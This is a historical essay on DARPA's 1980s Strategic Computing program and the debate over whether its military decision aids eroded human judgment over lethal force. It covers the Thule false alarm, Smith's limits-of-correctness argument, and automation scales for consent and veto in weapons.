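# Whether 1980s Military Decision Aids Pushed Toward Automated Lethal Decisions

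## The Strategic Computing program and the weapons of its time

From 1983 to 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, ran a machine intelligence research program called Strategic Computing. The program funded work on chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence, and tied that work to three military projects: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle.

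DARPA described the second and third of these as decision aids, which give a person information, warnings or recommended actions and leave the choice to that person. Critics, many of them computer scientists, objected that such machines would erode human judgment over the use of force. Suppose a machine finds the target, ranks the options and prepares the shot, and an officer then approves it. On one view, the officer has decided everything, because nothing happens without the approval. On another view, the officer has decided rather little, because a lethal decision includes the judgments it rests on, such as that an aircraft is hostile and about to attack, and the machine has already made those.

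### The plan of October 1983

DARPA dated its plan 28 October 1983 and put no authors' names on it. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, traced the text to a disagreement between Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA. Kahn, who wrote the early drafts, wanted to build up computing research broadly and trusted that military uses would follow, though he would not promise which ones or when. Cooper had to sell the program to the Pentagon and Congress, and he wanted machines that a general could picture, with dates attached. Kahn's draft of May 1983 already included a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned submarine, but Cooper still found it too inward-looking. While Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist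 who had just come from Xerox's Palo Alto research center, rewrite the plan with a small team in a contractor's offices. Kahn thought the result inflammatory and agreed to supply the timetables only if the document stayed anonymous.

The plan puts military applications first partly because Cooper needed them there to get the money. That is a reason to read its more enthusiastic passages with some caution, but not to dismiss them, since DARPA went on to award contracts for all three projects.

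A diagram in DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) shows the program as a stack of layers. The top layer is the goal, a broad base of machine intelligence technology for national security and economic strength. The layers below it are, in descending order, the three applications, the abilities they would need (vision, speech, natural language, expert systems), computer architectures, microelectronics, and the networks and design tools that all the researchers would share.

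DARPA called the link between the layers "pull". An application would need something that no existing computer could do, and this would require advances in the layers below. For example, DARPA wanted the land vehicle to travel at up to 60 kilometers an hour, so its vision system had to pick out roads and obstacles at that speed. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, DARPA estimated that this would take 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the day managed 30 to 40 million. DARPA therefore needed new parallel machines that were several hundred to several thousand times faster, and new chips to fit those machines into at most 15 cubic feet of a vehicle and run them on less than a kilowatt of power.

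DARPA therefore chose the three projects partly for the demands they would place on the technology. It also wanted the projects to involve the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and it said it might replace one project with another, for instance the land vehicle with an underwater one. The plan is good evidence of what DARPA hoped to demonstrate but weaker evidence of which weapons anyone meant to buy.

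DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It budgeted $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, but set no figures for the last two years. The three applications would receive $48 million of that first $295 million, about a sixth, and more than half would go to the layers of research supporting them. DARPA expected spending on applications to rise in the late 1980s. The money came more slowly than planned. Roland and Shiman put actual spending for 1985 at $68.2 million, and cuts by Congress left only about $104 million for 1986. Over the decade, DARPA spent roughly an extra $1 billion on the effort.

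### The three applications

The autonomous land vehicle was the only project with no operator aboard. DARPA's example was a reconnaissance vehicle that would cross up to 50 kilometers of open country, planning its route from digital maps and revising it as its sensors found obstacles. On arrival it would identify objects of interest and report back. DARPA also listed weapons delivery among the missions such vehicles could support.

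The Pilot's Associate was meant to help combat pilots, who had to make life-or-death decisions while handling large amounts of data, heavy radio traffic, and dozens of switches and knobs. It would take over lower-level chores and monitor the aircraft's systems. It would communicate by speech and store knowledge about the mission, the terrain, friendly forces and enemy tactics. DARPA estimated that monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, processed perhaps 100 times faster than the technology of the time allowed. Each pilot would train his own Associate to respond as he preferred. DARPA planned to test it first in simulators with combat pilots and then aboard research aircraft.

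Battle management means assessing a battle, comparing possible actions, issuing orders and following their execution. DARPA wanted a system that would help a carrier group with all of this, and said that no existing system directly helped a commander generate options or weigh their uncertainties. The machine would display the positions of both sides and suggest what the enemy intended, listing the most likely explanation first. It would then draw up courses of action, run a fast simulation of each, and rate the outcomes by the protection of its own forces, the damage to the enemy and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom a force may fire. After the commander chose a course of action, the machine would write and distribute the operation plan and track how events differed from the simulation.

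This is the closest match in the plan to the officer who approves a prepared shot. The plan leaves the selection entirely to the commander, but by then the machine has already suggested what the enemy intends, listed the choices and scored them.

In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a task force of outside advisers to the Pentagon called DARPA "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to push the technology forward and measure it. But the members disagreed about whether autonomous land, air or undersea vehicles would be of much use in combat, and about how soon any of the applications would arrive.

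### Expert systems and the radar that lost four aircraft

All three projects relied on expert systems, programs that reason with rules written down from human specialists. In an invented example, a rule might rank an aircraft as a probable attacker if it is closing on the ship, losing height and not answering radio warnings. A working system would hold hundreds or thousands of such rules in a "knowledge base", separate from the part of the program that applies them. When the facts it has meet a rule's conditions, the program draws the rule's conclusion, which becomes a new fact for other rules to use. A rule about which missile to recommend might then use the aircraft's ranking.

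The invented rule also relies on human judgment, which a specialist exercised in advance by choosing those three observations and leaving out others, such as whether the aircraft is flying along a commercial air route. The officer on watch sees the ranking that results from those choices.

DARPA saw two advantages in expert systems over ordinary software: they could show the reasoning that led to a conclusion, and people could change their stored knowledge quickly without rebuilding the whole program. DARPA wrote that expert systems had already matched capable humans at situation analysis. The Defense Science Board task force contrasted a laboratory demonstration, with 100 rules and a day to respond, with a life-or-death battlefield application that would need 10,000 rules and an answer in one second. It warned that obtaining all those rules might cost more than everything else combined.

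DARPA illustrated the need for rules that people could change quickly with an example from what it called only "a recent conflict". One side had a computer-controlled radar designed to acquire and track aircraft automatically, even through evasive maneuvers and decoys. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to defeat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost track of all four aircraft. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it into the machine. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test a correction, and fly the new software out to the radar sites, which took several days even as a crash program.

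DARPA did not name the war or give a source, so the story works better as an illustration than as evidence. DARPA concluded that the radar had failed because it was rigid, and that the remedy was a more adaptable machine. Until such machines existed, commanders facing a surprise would often be "forced to rely solely on their people". Here DARPA presented reliance on people as a shortcoming of the technology. A few pages earlier, it had instead said that intelligent machines would take over complex tasks and leave people freer to set objectives and make the important judgments.

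### What was already automatic

Weapons were being automated without the technology that the Strategic Computing program set out to develop. DARPA counted certain "smart" munitions and cruise missiles as autonomous systems, and noted that some autonomous systems were already in useful operation. It also reported that commanders worried about the role such systems would play in the transition from peace to war, when rules of engagement can change quickly. Three air defense weapons of the period show how far firing had been automated.

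The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defense against incoming missiles. The US Navy began fitting it to ships in 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, the gun searches for targets, determines which are threats, tracks them, fires, and checks whether to keep firing. The crew can stop it but does not have to approve each burst.

Aegis, which joins a ship's radar, computers and missiles into one defense system, entered service in January 1983 on the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga*, nine months before DARPA issued its Strategic Computing plan. Crews can run it at several levels of automation. At the highest level, they set the criteria for a threat in advance, and the system launches missiles at anything that meets them unless someone intervenes.

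The Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, reached its first operational units in the mid-1980s, after the Strategic Computing plan appeared, but the Army had been developing it since the 1960s. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each launch. In its automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and launches on its own, while the operators watch and can hold fire.

These dates show that the Navy had a machine at sea that could fire by itself before Strategic Computing began, which rules out the simplest charge against DARPA, that the program introduced such machines. They don't show whether the program carried automatic firing further. The older weapons sorted targets largely by things a radar can measure, such as speed, height and heading. DARPA wanted machines that could judge things that are harder to measure, including what an enemy intended, and it expected defense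 against nuclear missiles to rely almost completely on automated systems.

### Timeline, 1983–1993

Most of these dates come from Roland and Shiman.

- **January 1983:** The Navy commissions the *Ticonderoga*, its first ship with Aegis.
- **28 October 1983:** DARPA issues the Strategic Computing plan.
- **8 December 1983:** Congress approves the program in a defense spending act, and President Reagan signs it the same day.
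- **August 1984:** DARPA awards the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the land vehicle.
- **May 1985:** The vehicle follows a road near Denver for 1,016 meters, at about a meter per second.
- **February 1986:** Two teams, under Lockheed-Georgia and McDonnell Aircraft, win contracts for the Pilot's Associate.
- **Early 1986:** The Navy installs a battle management system for testing aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. In March, a test bed for a second system starts up at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii.
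- **November 1987:** The land vehicle averages 14 kilometers an hour in its last formal demonstration and steers around trash cans in its path.
- **April 1988:** DARPA cancels the land vehicle. The program's yearly budget reaches its highest point, $132 million.
- **1993:** Strategic Computing ends without the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised. Its leaders have by then moved their effort to a successor, high performance computing.

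## The critics' charge and the defenders' answer

Much of the case against Strategic Computing comes from Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, three members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. They published a short assessment of DARPA's plan in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985, and *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it a few months later. They objected to relying on automated decisions in critical military situations, where they thought computers and people alike might be unable to decide reliably. They did not object to the underlying research or to military projects as such, and they called artificial intelligence an important new technology.

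The critics wrote essays and talks, and they left some steps for the reader to fill in. Set out in order, the charge runs:

1. The plans gave machines steps that belonged to human judgment.
2. Faster war leaves people too little time to review the machine's output.
3. People under pressure accept that output.
4. The machines cannot judge situations that their makers did not foresee.
5. Techniques built for advice carry over to weapons that fire alone.

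The conclusion is that a person formally in charge may no longer exercise judgment.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to reach the conclusion. If a machine takes over part of the judging, and the people in charge accept its work without time to check it, they have stopped judging, even if the machine is right every time. Premise 4 explains why this matters. Premise 5 supports a separate charge, that research on advisory systems would lead to weapons under less human control. A reader could accept either charge and reject the other.

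### What the critics wrote

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made a strong form of the first claim, writing that DARPA promoted the view that machines could largely, if not totally, replace people in critical decisions. Their main evidence was DARPA's remark that a defense against nuclear missiles would rely almost completely on automated systems. They took this to mean that DARPA wanted automatic control of strategic weapons, but they read too much into it. DARPA gave missile defense as an extreme example of something that worried commanders, and none of its three projects was a missile defense.

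The critics also shortened a DARPA quotation in their favor. DARPA had written that leaders facing a surprise would keep using computers for routine tasks but would "often" have to rely solely on their people. The critics cut the mention of routine tasks and the word "often", which made DARPA sound far more dismissive of existing computers, and of unaided people, than it had been.

A more modest version of the claim is better supported. DARPA wanted the carrier group's system to suggest what the enemy intended, draw up the options and score them, which are all steps in a commander's judgment. The critics quoted DARPA's description of that system, but most of their examples came from nuclear war.

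On the question of time, the critics pointed to three trends: weapons were becoming more powerful, planning was moving further from execution in both time and distance, and everything was happening faster. Together, these trends had produced two countries that could destroy each other in less than an hour. DARPA had noticed the speed too. As the critics paraphrased its reasoning, fast battles push commanders to rely on computers, but existing computers can't handle the uncertainty and people can't cope with the complexity unaided, so the military needs better computers. The critics found this ironic because similar technology had helped create the problem.

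The critics offered the least support for the claim that people under pressure accept the machine's output. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman warned of a "false sense of security" among policymakers and the public, not among officers at a screen. Similarly, Thompson wrote in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that automated decision making had captured the imagination of civilian and military planners. These claims are about the people who fund and order machines, and officials can oversell a system to Congress while its crew distrusts it.

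Yet the charge depends heavily on what the crew does. The critics held both that the machines would not work and that they would displace human judgment. These claims can both be true if people trust unreliable machines, though few would hand a decision to a machine that plainly fails. Borenstein, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was less worried about the "decision support systems" that researchers had been discussing with NATO. He thought they might bring new dangers if they ever became generally useful, but that this was unlikely soon. He saw little short-term harm in a weak system, whereas the charge set out above implies that a weak system that people trust does the most harm.

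The closest statement of premise 5 is in a longer assessment by the same three authors, printed in the magazine *Cybernetic* (1985). They wrote that applications as different as missile guidance and hospital records share a large base of general-purpose hardware and software. They were explaining why most researchers had not concerned themselves with the uses of their work, but it also implies that one project's techniques are available to the next.

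In 1988, another critic, Chris Hables Gray, linked the program to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles, which its opponents called Star Wars. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, Gray described SDI's battle management software as part of Strategic Computing in concept, though not in administration. Gizmodo also reported that the people who ran Strategic Computing at the highest levels deny any connection.

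If there was a connection, it matters because the shield, as *Computing, research, and war* described it, would have to find and destroy targets more or less in real time and without human intervention.

DARPA's own plan gives premise 5 some support. DARPA wanted a stock of machine intelligence technology that engineers could scale and mix "in countless ways for diverse applications". It also suggested that the military might launch completely autonomous vehicles on long-range attack missions in place of simple guided missiles. Although the plan describes hopes rather than results, it shows that DARPA expected techniques developed for one application to be used in others.

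### The moon over Thule

The critics argued premise 4, about unforeseen situations, in the most detail, and their main example was a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat in an informal conference had reasons to doubt it. The warning system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. No counterattack followed. The radar was picking up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon. When people first recognized the problem, they tried to override it but failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

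Smith (1985) told this story in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a congress of physicians against nuclear war, drawing on 1960 newspaper reports and a later book. The Defense Department had spent millions of dollars on program verification, which is proving mathematically that a program is correct. Smith concluded that such a proof would not have prevented the alarm at Thule.

A proof of this kind compares a specification, which describes the result the programmers want, with a program, which lists the steps for getting it. In a small example from Smith, the specification asks for two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it always satisfies the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof contains no mistake, but the specification lacks the condition that neither number may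 be 1. After the programmer adds that condition, the program might return −1 and −14, which still isn't what the programmer wanted.

The proof therefore shows only that the two texts agree, and both can contain the same oversight. Smith thought calling this "correctness" was somewhere between misleading and immoral, and proposed "relative consistency" instead. He still thought the exercise was useful, because programmers often find errors while attempting the proof.

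Both texts also depend on a model, by which Smith meant a way of conceiving the world that keeps some details and ignores others. For example, a traffic light's computer may use a model in which everything on the road contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the surface. Bicycles don't, so cyclists have trouble with the lights. Every model has to leave things out, because nobody could compute with the whole world, but the machine's actions also affect the parts its model ignores.

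Smith argued that computer scientists had a precise theory of how a program relates to its model but no theory of how the model relates to the world. The alarm at Thule occurred because the designers' model did not allow for the moon. They could have proved their program consistent with its specification and still received the same alarm.

Smith answered the objection that more careful designers might have thought of the moon by imagining a refrigerator ordered from an outside supplier. The buyer can specify the temperature, power consumption, price and volume, and still forget to rule out a refrigerator that throws projectiles across the kitchen when someone opens the door. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked.

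Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made the same point using the example of giving a friend directions. Nobody lists the fallen trees, accidents and flat tires the friend might encounter, because the friend can deal with them, and nobody can predict what background knowledge the friend will need. They concluded that expert systems had less common sense than a small child.

Testing doesn't close the gap either. People usually come to trust a program after it has worked for some time in real use, with some failures along the way. No one could test SDI like that without a nuclear attack. Engineers could simulate one, but Smith pointed out that a simulation uses the same sort of model as the program. If the designers forgot to account for the moon, the simulation would probably omit it too.

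Parnas (1985) thought the size of the missile defense software for the Strategic Defense Initiative would make it harder to get right, though this was not his main argument. Programmers could then prove things about programs of up to several hundred lines, and the system would need an estimated 10 million lines or more. He also did not expect artificial intelligence or program verification to make the software reliable.

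### How far the argument reaches

Not every false alarm supports premise 4. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman listed several others from American warning systems. A flock of geese set off one. In another, a failing chip put random numbers into a message about how many missiles were coming. In a third, an operator mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system treated a simulated attack as real.

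Gaps in the model are one source of trouble among several. The designers hadn't allowed for the geese or the moon, but the chip was a hardware fault and the tape was a person's mistake, and better engineering might prevent both. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, discussed Smith's argument and pointed to a large collection of computer failures with many causes, some mundane, some due to human carelessness, and some so subtle that only experience revealed them.

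The argument also applies more to some tasks than others, as Smith accepted. He borrowed the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for areas where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance. His examples were blood infections, warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. Models do much worse where events depend on what people intend.

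This divides DARPA's own list of tasks. Monitoring an aircraft's hydraulics is about as systematic as running a warehouse, and an expert system could plausibly do it well. Working out what an enemy fleet intends to do is much less systematic, especially when the enemy is trying to mislead.

Smith also applied the argument to people, who reason from partial models too. He wrote that a plan to let a computer decide in a few seconds whether to annihilate Europe should make us uneasy, and so should a plan to give a person the same few seconds. He suggested using treaty negotiations to slow the weapons down.

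His argument therefore doesn't show that people judge better than machines in general. At Thule they did better because they knew things that a radar cannot measure and had time to raise them. Without that time, a person has little advantage over the machine, so premise 4 is much more alarming if premise 2, about the shortage of time, is also true.

Adding a person to the system has its own drawbacks. As Smith described the dilemma, designers who exclude human intervention can be more confident about how the system will behave, while designers who allow it give people a chance to catch a mistake. But those people may also make mistakes. The designers of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had allowed for a good deal of intervention, and in the 1979 accident the operators did the wrong things.

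Engineers sometimes avoid the dilemma by specifying the system's behavior relative to whatever the operators do. Smith objected that they then prove the wrong thing. They can show that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line, but people want to know whether it will launch a missile only if the attack is real.

### The defenders in their own words

In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky looked back on a critical chapter he had published about the program in 1987. He called the replies from the program's Defense Department advocates "blustering" and accused the computer scientists who supported it of evasions. The defenders' case is better than his description suggests.

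Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, testified about the Strategic Computing program to the House Armed Services Committee in early 1984. *Electronic News*, a trade paper, reported his testimony on 19 March, and a critic of the program copied the article to an online discussion group (Newman, 1984, *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*). Cooper expected future computers to take part in military assessments and perhaps to predict the consequences of proposed actions, so that the commander and his staff could concentrate on "the larger strategic issues" instead of managing an enormous flow of information. Pentagon officials told Congress that "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling complex weapons.

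The strongest version of this defense starts with what officers faced without the machines. DARPA thought that tank and ship crews were as overloaded as combat pilots. An overloaded officer misses much of the evidence, and nobody has chosen which parts he misses. If a machine handles the routine work, he has more attention left for the objectives and judgments that DARPA wanted to leave to people.

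On this view, the aids restore some of the human judgment that fast war had already taken away. This view also exposes a weakness in the critics' charge. An officer who uses a machine should be compared with the same overloaded officer without one, but critics tend to use a calm, well-informed officer who doesn't need a machine as the comparison.

DARPA's two technical selling points, that expert systems could show their reasoning and that people could change the rules quickly, also answer parts of the charge. An officer who can read the machine's reasoning doesn't have to take its conclusion on trust, which bears directly on premise 3. But the explanation can list only the rules the program used, so it leaves out any consideration that nobody wrote down.

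If Thule had used an expert system in 1960, the system might have explained that strong echoes were coming over the horizon and that missiles produce such echoes. Every step would have looked reasonable. To spot the error, an officer would have needed a few minutes to realize that the moon could also produce the echoes, or to remember that Khrushchev was in New York.

Quick changes to the rules help after the first surprise. They might have shortened the delay in DARPA's story of the confused radar, but they would not have helped against the first group of aircraft. A shorter delay could save many lives in a conventional war, but quick changes would help very little in a nuclear crisis, where the first mistake could start the war.

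Mark Stefik's *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), an assessment in *Communications of the ACM*, put the program in the context of DARPA's ordinary work. DARPA's founders had meant it to promote research relevant to military problems and to make advanced technology available to the armed forces, so military purposes were not new to the agency. Most of its money had gone to ordnance and aerospace, and about 10 percent to computer science.

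This partly answers the longer critique in *Cybernetic*, which complained that DARPA had gained control of much leading computer research and now meant to direct it toward much more specifically military ends. But a tenth of DARPA's budget could still be a large fraction of the money available to American computer scientists, and the critics were worried about that fraction.

A similar exchange took place in the online group. Newman objected that DARPA's defenders used to say military and civilian research had the same goals, while the Pentagon now said it was aiming its computers specifically at "critical military applications". The moderator replied that earlier work, such as research on computer vision, had also had military goals and had still been useful to civilian industry.

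This is a fair defense of the funding, but it makes premise 5 more plausible. Techniques that can move from a weapons project to a factory can presumably also move from an advisory system to a weapon. Cooper himself told Congress that the balance of military power might come to depend on applying "superintelligent computers" to the control of advanced weapons.

He also gave the critics their best anecdote. In April 1984, the *Los Angeles Times* reported a discussion between senators and a panel that included Cooper and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted it at length. The senators and the panel were discussing a space-based laser that would have to hit Soviet missiles so soon after launch that the White House might have no time to decide, and a computer might have to decide instead. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president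 that he was out of the decision. Keyworth said he certainly hadn't. Senator Joseph Biden then asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, and Cooper answered: "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that he didn't want Cooper running the program.

This remark is weaker evidence than the critics thought, because Cooper was talking about missile defense, not the pilot's assistant or the carrier system, and he may have been making a poor joke. Still, it is hard to reconcile with his testimony to the House. He described the machine there as giving the commander room to exercise his judgment, but in this remark it would protect the country from the president's judgment.

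### Authority and knowledge

The defenders and critics were often answering different questions. The defenders said the commander holds authority because he or she sets the objective, chooses the course of action and can refuse the machine's advice. The critics asked what that commander can still know and weigh.

Suppose a system shows an admiral three courses of action, each with a score, and he picks the second. He has full authority and could have rejected all three. But the screen omits courses the programmers never thought of, such as waiting an hour while diplomats make a telephone call, and the scores depend on the machine's estimate that the enemy means to attack. The admiral is exercising judgment if he understands these limits and has time to question them. Otherwise, he has weighed only a small part of the decision.

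A defender could fairly reply that admirals have always depended on staff officers, who also filter information and forget options. But an admiral who has doubts can ask a staff officer what else might explain the enemy's movements, and the officer can draw on anything he knows, including the morning's news, whereas an expert system can use only its facts and rules. This difference matters only if the admiral has time to ask.

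The two sides also had different kinds of war in mind. The critics took their examples from nuclear warning and missile defense, where decisions may take minutes or seconds and a mistake could be irreversible. DARPA's plans for the pilot and the carrier group mainly concerned battles between conventional forces, in which commanders can recover from some mistakes and learn from them. The argument from Thule is therefore weaker against the projects DARPA was starting than against the missile shield it mentioned in passing.

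DARPA and its critics also disagreed about the speed of war. DARPA treated it as a fact that commanders had to live with and offered machines to help them keep up, while the critics saw a danger that governments had created and could reduce. The critics considered a faster computer a technical answer to a problem that would remain "profoundly human" and political.

### What would refute each premise

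Most of the charge is open to evidence, although not all of the same kind.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines take over steps of judgment | Partly about documents, partly about what counts as judgment | Designs in which people assess the enemy and draw up the options themselves, while the machine only supplies facts |
| 2. There is too little time for review | Empirical | Timings from exercises and combat in which operators usually have time to check the output against other evidence |
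| 3. People under pressure accept the output | Empirical | Trials in which trained people under realistic pressure catch the machine's errors about as well as they catch errors from other sources |
| 4. Machines fail in unforeseen situations | Partly empirical, partly conceptual | Machines that handle new situations as well as people who have the same time and access to the same information |
| 5. Techniques carry over to weapons that fire alone | Historical | Records that trace the technology of those weapons to other sources and find no contribution from the decision aids |

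The first premise is a claim about what DARPA planned, so evidence could disprove it. But people who read the same document may still disagree about whether "judgment" means only the final choice or also the assessments behind it.

Premise 4 includes the claim that every model leaves something out. No experiment could refute this, but it is too general to settle much, since it is as true of a weather forecast or an officer's training as of an expert system. The useful question is how often the missing part changes the right decision, which people can investigate by counting failures. The claim that computers lack common sense described the expert systems of 1985, and better machines could make it out of date without affecting Smith's argument about models.

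Researchers could test the conclusion separately by simulating an attack in which the machine recommends firing. They would give some of the officers a fact from outside the machine's model, such as the news that the enemy's leader is visiting New York. If those officers hold their fire more often than the others, they are still exercising some judgment. If the news makes no difference to them, the critics have a point, even if every officer was free to say no.

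## What a human in the loop could mean

Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person takes part in any stage of a machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The term covers both an officer who studies a radar contact for ten minutes before deciding what it is and one who presses a key when a light comes on. An officer may be free to refuse at several points in an attack, and that freedom matters more at some points than at others.

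### Seven steps to a shot

An engagement is the whole encounter between a weapon and a possible target. Breaking it into steps makes the phrase "human in the loop" more exact. A person can do any of these steps while a machine does the others.

| Step | Question to settle | Work that a machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | Search with radar and discard echoes that look like clutter |
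| Identify | What is it? | Compare its speed, height and radio signals with known types |
| Judge hostile intent | Does it mean to attack? | Apply rules to its course and behavior |
| Choose a response | Warn, evade, wait or shoot? | List the options and rank them |
| Authorize | May this weapon fire at this target? | Compare the case with criteria that the crew set earlier |
| Fire | When, and aimed where? | Aim and launch |
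| Stop | Has anything changed? | Watch for a change and break off |

Real crews don't always follow this order. They may warn an aircraft, watch how it reacts, and then reconsider what it is.

By 1983, according to DARPA, computers had replaced human operators in certain surveillance and monitoring tasks, and the Phalanx gun could aim and fire by itself. The steps between surveillance and firing were harder to automate. The Air Force Studies Board, a group of outside advisers, had looked into moving the "cognitive content" of flying a fighter and managing its weapons from the crew to an automated system. According to Hennessy's *Report on USAF Studies Board Workshop on Automation in Combat Aircraft*, the advisers considered weapons delivery and fire control promising candidates for automation in the 1990s, but thought that nobody could yet automate, with any confidence, telling friend from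 foe beyond visual range. They wanted more work on this problem because longer-range weapons would make it more important.

Machines were therefore closer to firing weapons well than to identifying targets well. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect human judgment by keeping a person at the "authorize" step. Suppose a machine labels a friendly transport plane as an enemy bomber, and an officer authorizes a missile strike on it. The officer was in the loop, but the mistake happened at an earlier step. An officer who identified the aircraft himself and left the rest to the machine would have had more influence over whether the plane's crew lived.

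Even detection involves choices about what people will know. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives an example from airliners. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must commit to flying. The designers delay the bell because an alarm at the wrong moment can do more harm than the fire. The pilots remain in command throughout, but the designers have decided when the bell will tell them about the fire.

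### Consent, veto and advance permission

At the "authorize" step, designers can choose among three arrangements:

- **Consent:** the machine waits, without limit, until the operator tells it to act.
- **Veto:** the machine acts unless the operator stops it in time.
- **Advance permission:** the operator authorizes a type of action beforehand, and the machine later takes it without asking again.

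The arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose a missile battery picks out a target while its operator is on the line to headquarters. Under consent, the battery holds its fire, and an enemy bomber may get through. Under a veto, the battery fires when the time runs out, and the crew of a friendly aircraft may die. Under advance permission, the battery also fires, perhaps before the operator has looked at the target. The designer's choice of arrangement therefore partly determines which kind of mistake an inattentive operator will cause.

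Some weapons combine advance permission with a veto. The crew of a Phalanx gives permission by switching the gun to automatic, and can still stop it. Soldiers also receive advance permission, through rules of engagement that set out what they may shoot at. But a soldier may notice that a case fits the wording of his orders and not their purpose, while a machine checks only the criteria it has.

Requiring consent gives the most protection against inattention, but it has two weaknesses. First, although the machine waits indefinitely for an answer, an incoming missile may leave the operator only twenty seconds to give one. Second, an operator can consent by pressing the button every time without looking.

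### Two scales of automation

Engineers were sorting such arrangements into scales before Strategic Computing began. The best-known scale appeared in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They had no weapons in mind. They were countering a popular notion that a system was either automated or it was not, according to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Most people know the scale from a shorter version that Sheridan published in 1992 and Inagaki reprinted. In paraphrase, it runs:

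1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one action.
5. It carries out that action if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
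9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Consent is level 5 on this scale and a veto is level 6. Advance permission has no level of its own, but an operator could give it by switching on a system that then runs at level 7 or above.

About ten years later, Joe McDaniel of the Air Force's aerospace medical laboratory in Ohio wrote a scale for fighter cockpits in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*. He objected that the earlier scale covered only decisions, while designers were automating many other things in a cockpit. He treated automation as authority that the pilot in command hands to a system and can take back at will. His eleven levels run from 0, where the pilot controls a function continuously, to 10, and five of them matter most here.

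| McDaniel's level | How it works | If the pilot does nothing | Nearest level in Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Operator aiding | The machine gives the pilot processed information, such as suggested actions or a preview of what is likely to happen. It takes no other action. | Nothing happens | 2 to 4 |
| 5. Optional path | The machine shows a list of two or more options and halts indefinitely until the pilot picks one. | Nothing happens | No exact match |
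| 6. Consent | The machine displays the action it is about to take, then pauses indefinitely. It continues only after a "GO" from the pilot. | Nothing happens | 5 |
| 7. Optional consent, or fixed delay | The machine announces the action, waits for a fixed period so that the pilot can override it, then acts. | The machine acts | 6 |
| 10. Total | The machine does the whole function. The pilot needn't watch it or respond, though he can see the results and can disable it. | The machine acts | 7 to 10 |

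A level's number is ambiguous unless the scale is named, because level 5 means approving a single suggestion on one scale and choosing from a list on the other. McDaniel's name for level 7 is also misleading, because a pilot who stays silent through the delay has failed to veto, which isn't consent in the ordinary sense.

McDaniel added sixteen rules for applying the levels to fighters. He called them preliminary and said the views were his own, so they were not Air Force policy. He endorsed no particular program, although DARPA and the Air Force were then developing the Pilot's Associate. The rules are still useful evidence of how far a careful designer inside the Air Force could go in defining what a pilot's authority over weapons required.

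### Enabling a process and approving a shot

McDaniel's third rule is that the decision to fire weapons "cannot be totally automated". At a minimum, the pilot must give informed consent "to enable an otherwise automated process".

The two halves of the rule can give different results. Suppose a pilot switches on an automatic firing mode at noon, over an area where his commanders expect only enemy aircraft. The machine fires at one aircraft at 12:02, another at 12:09 and a third at 12:20. The pilot's informed consent at noon enabled an otherwise automated process, which satisfies the minimum. Yet he made no decision about the third aircraft, which may not have taken off when he threw the switch. If the rule requires approval of each shot, he needed to consent three times.

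Other passages in the paper favor the stricter reading. McDaniel wrote that the use of lethal weapons requires the judgment of the human operator, and that the pilot, whose own authority is delegated, cannot delegate it further to a machine. He would probably have objected to letting a pilot authorize twenty minutes of automatic firing with one switch. But he listed consenting and enabling separately among the tasks that designers can assign to either the pilot or the machine, so he knew that they were different acts. His minimum rule combines them but does not specify how many shots one act of consent can cover, so a contractor who wanted to build the switch could have cited the rule to justify it.

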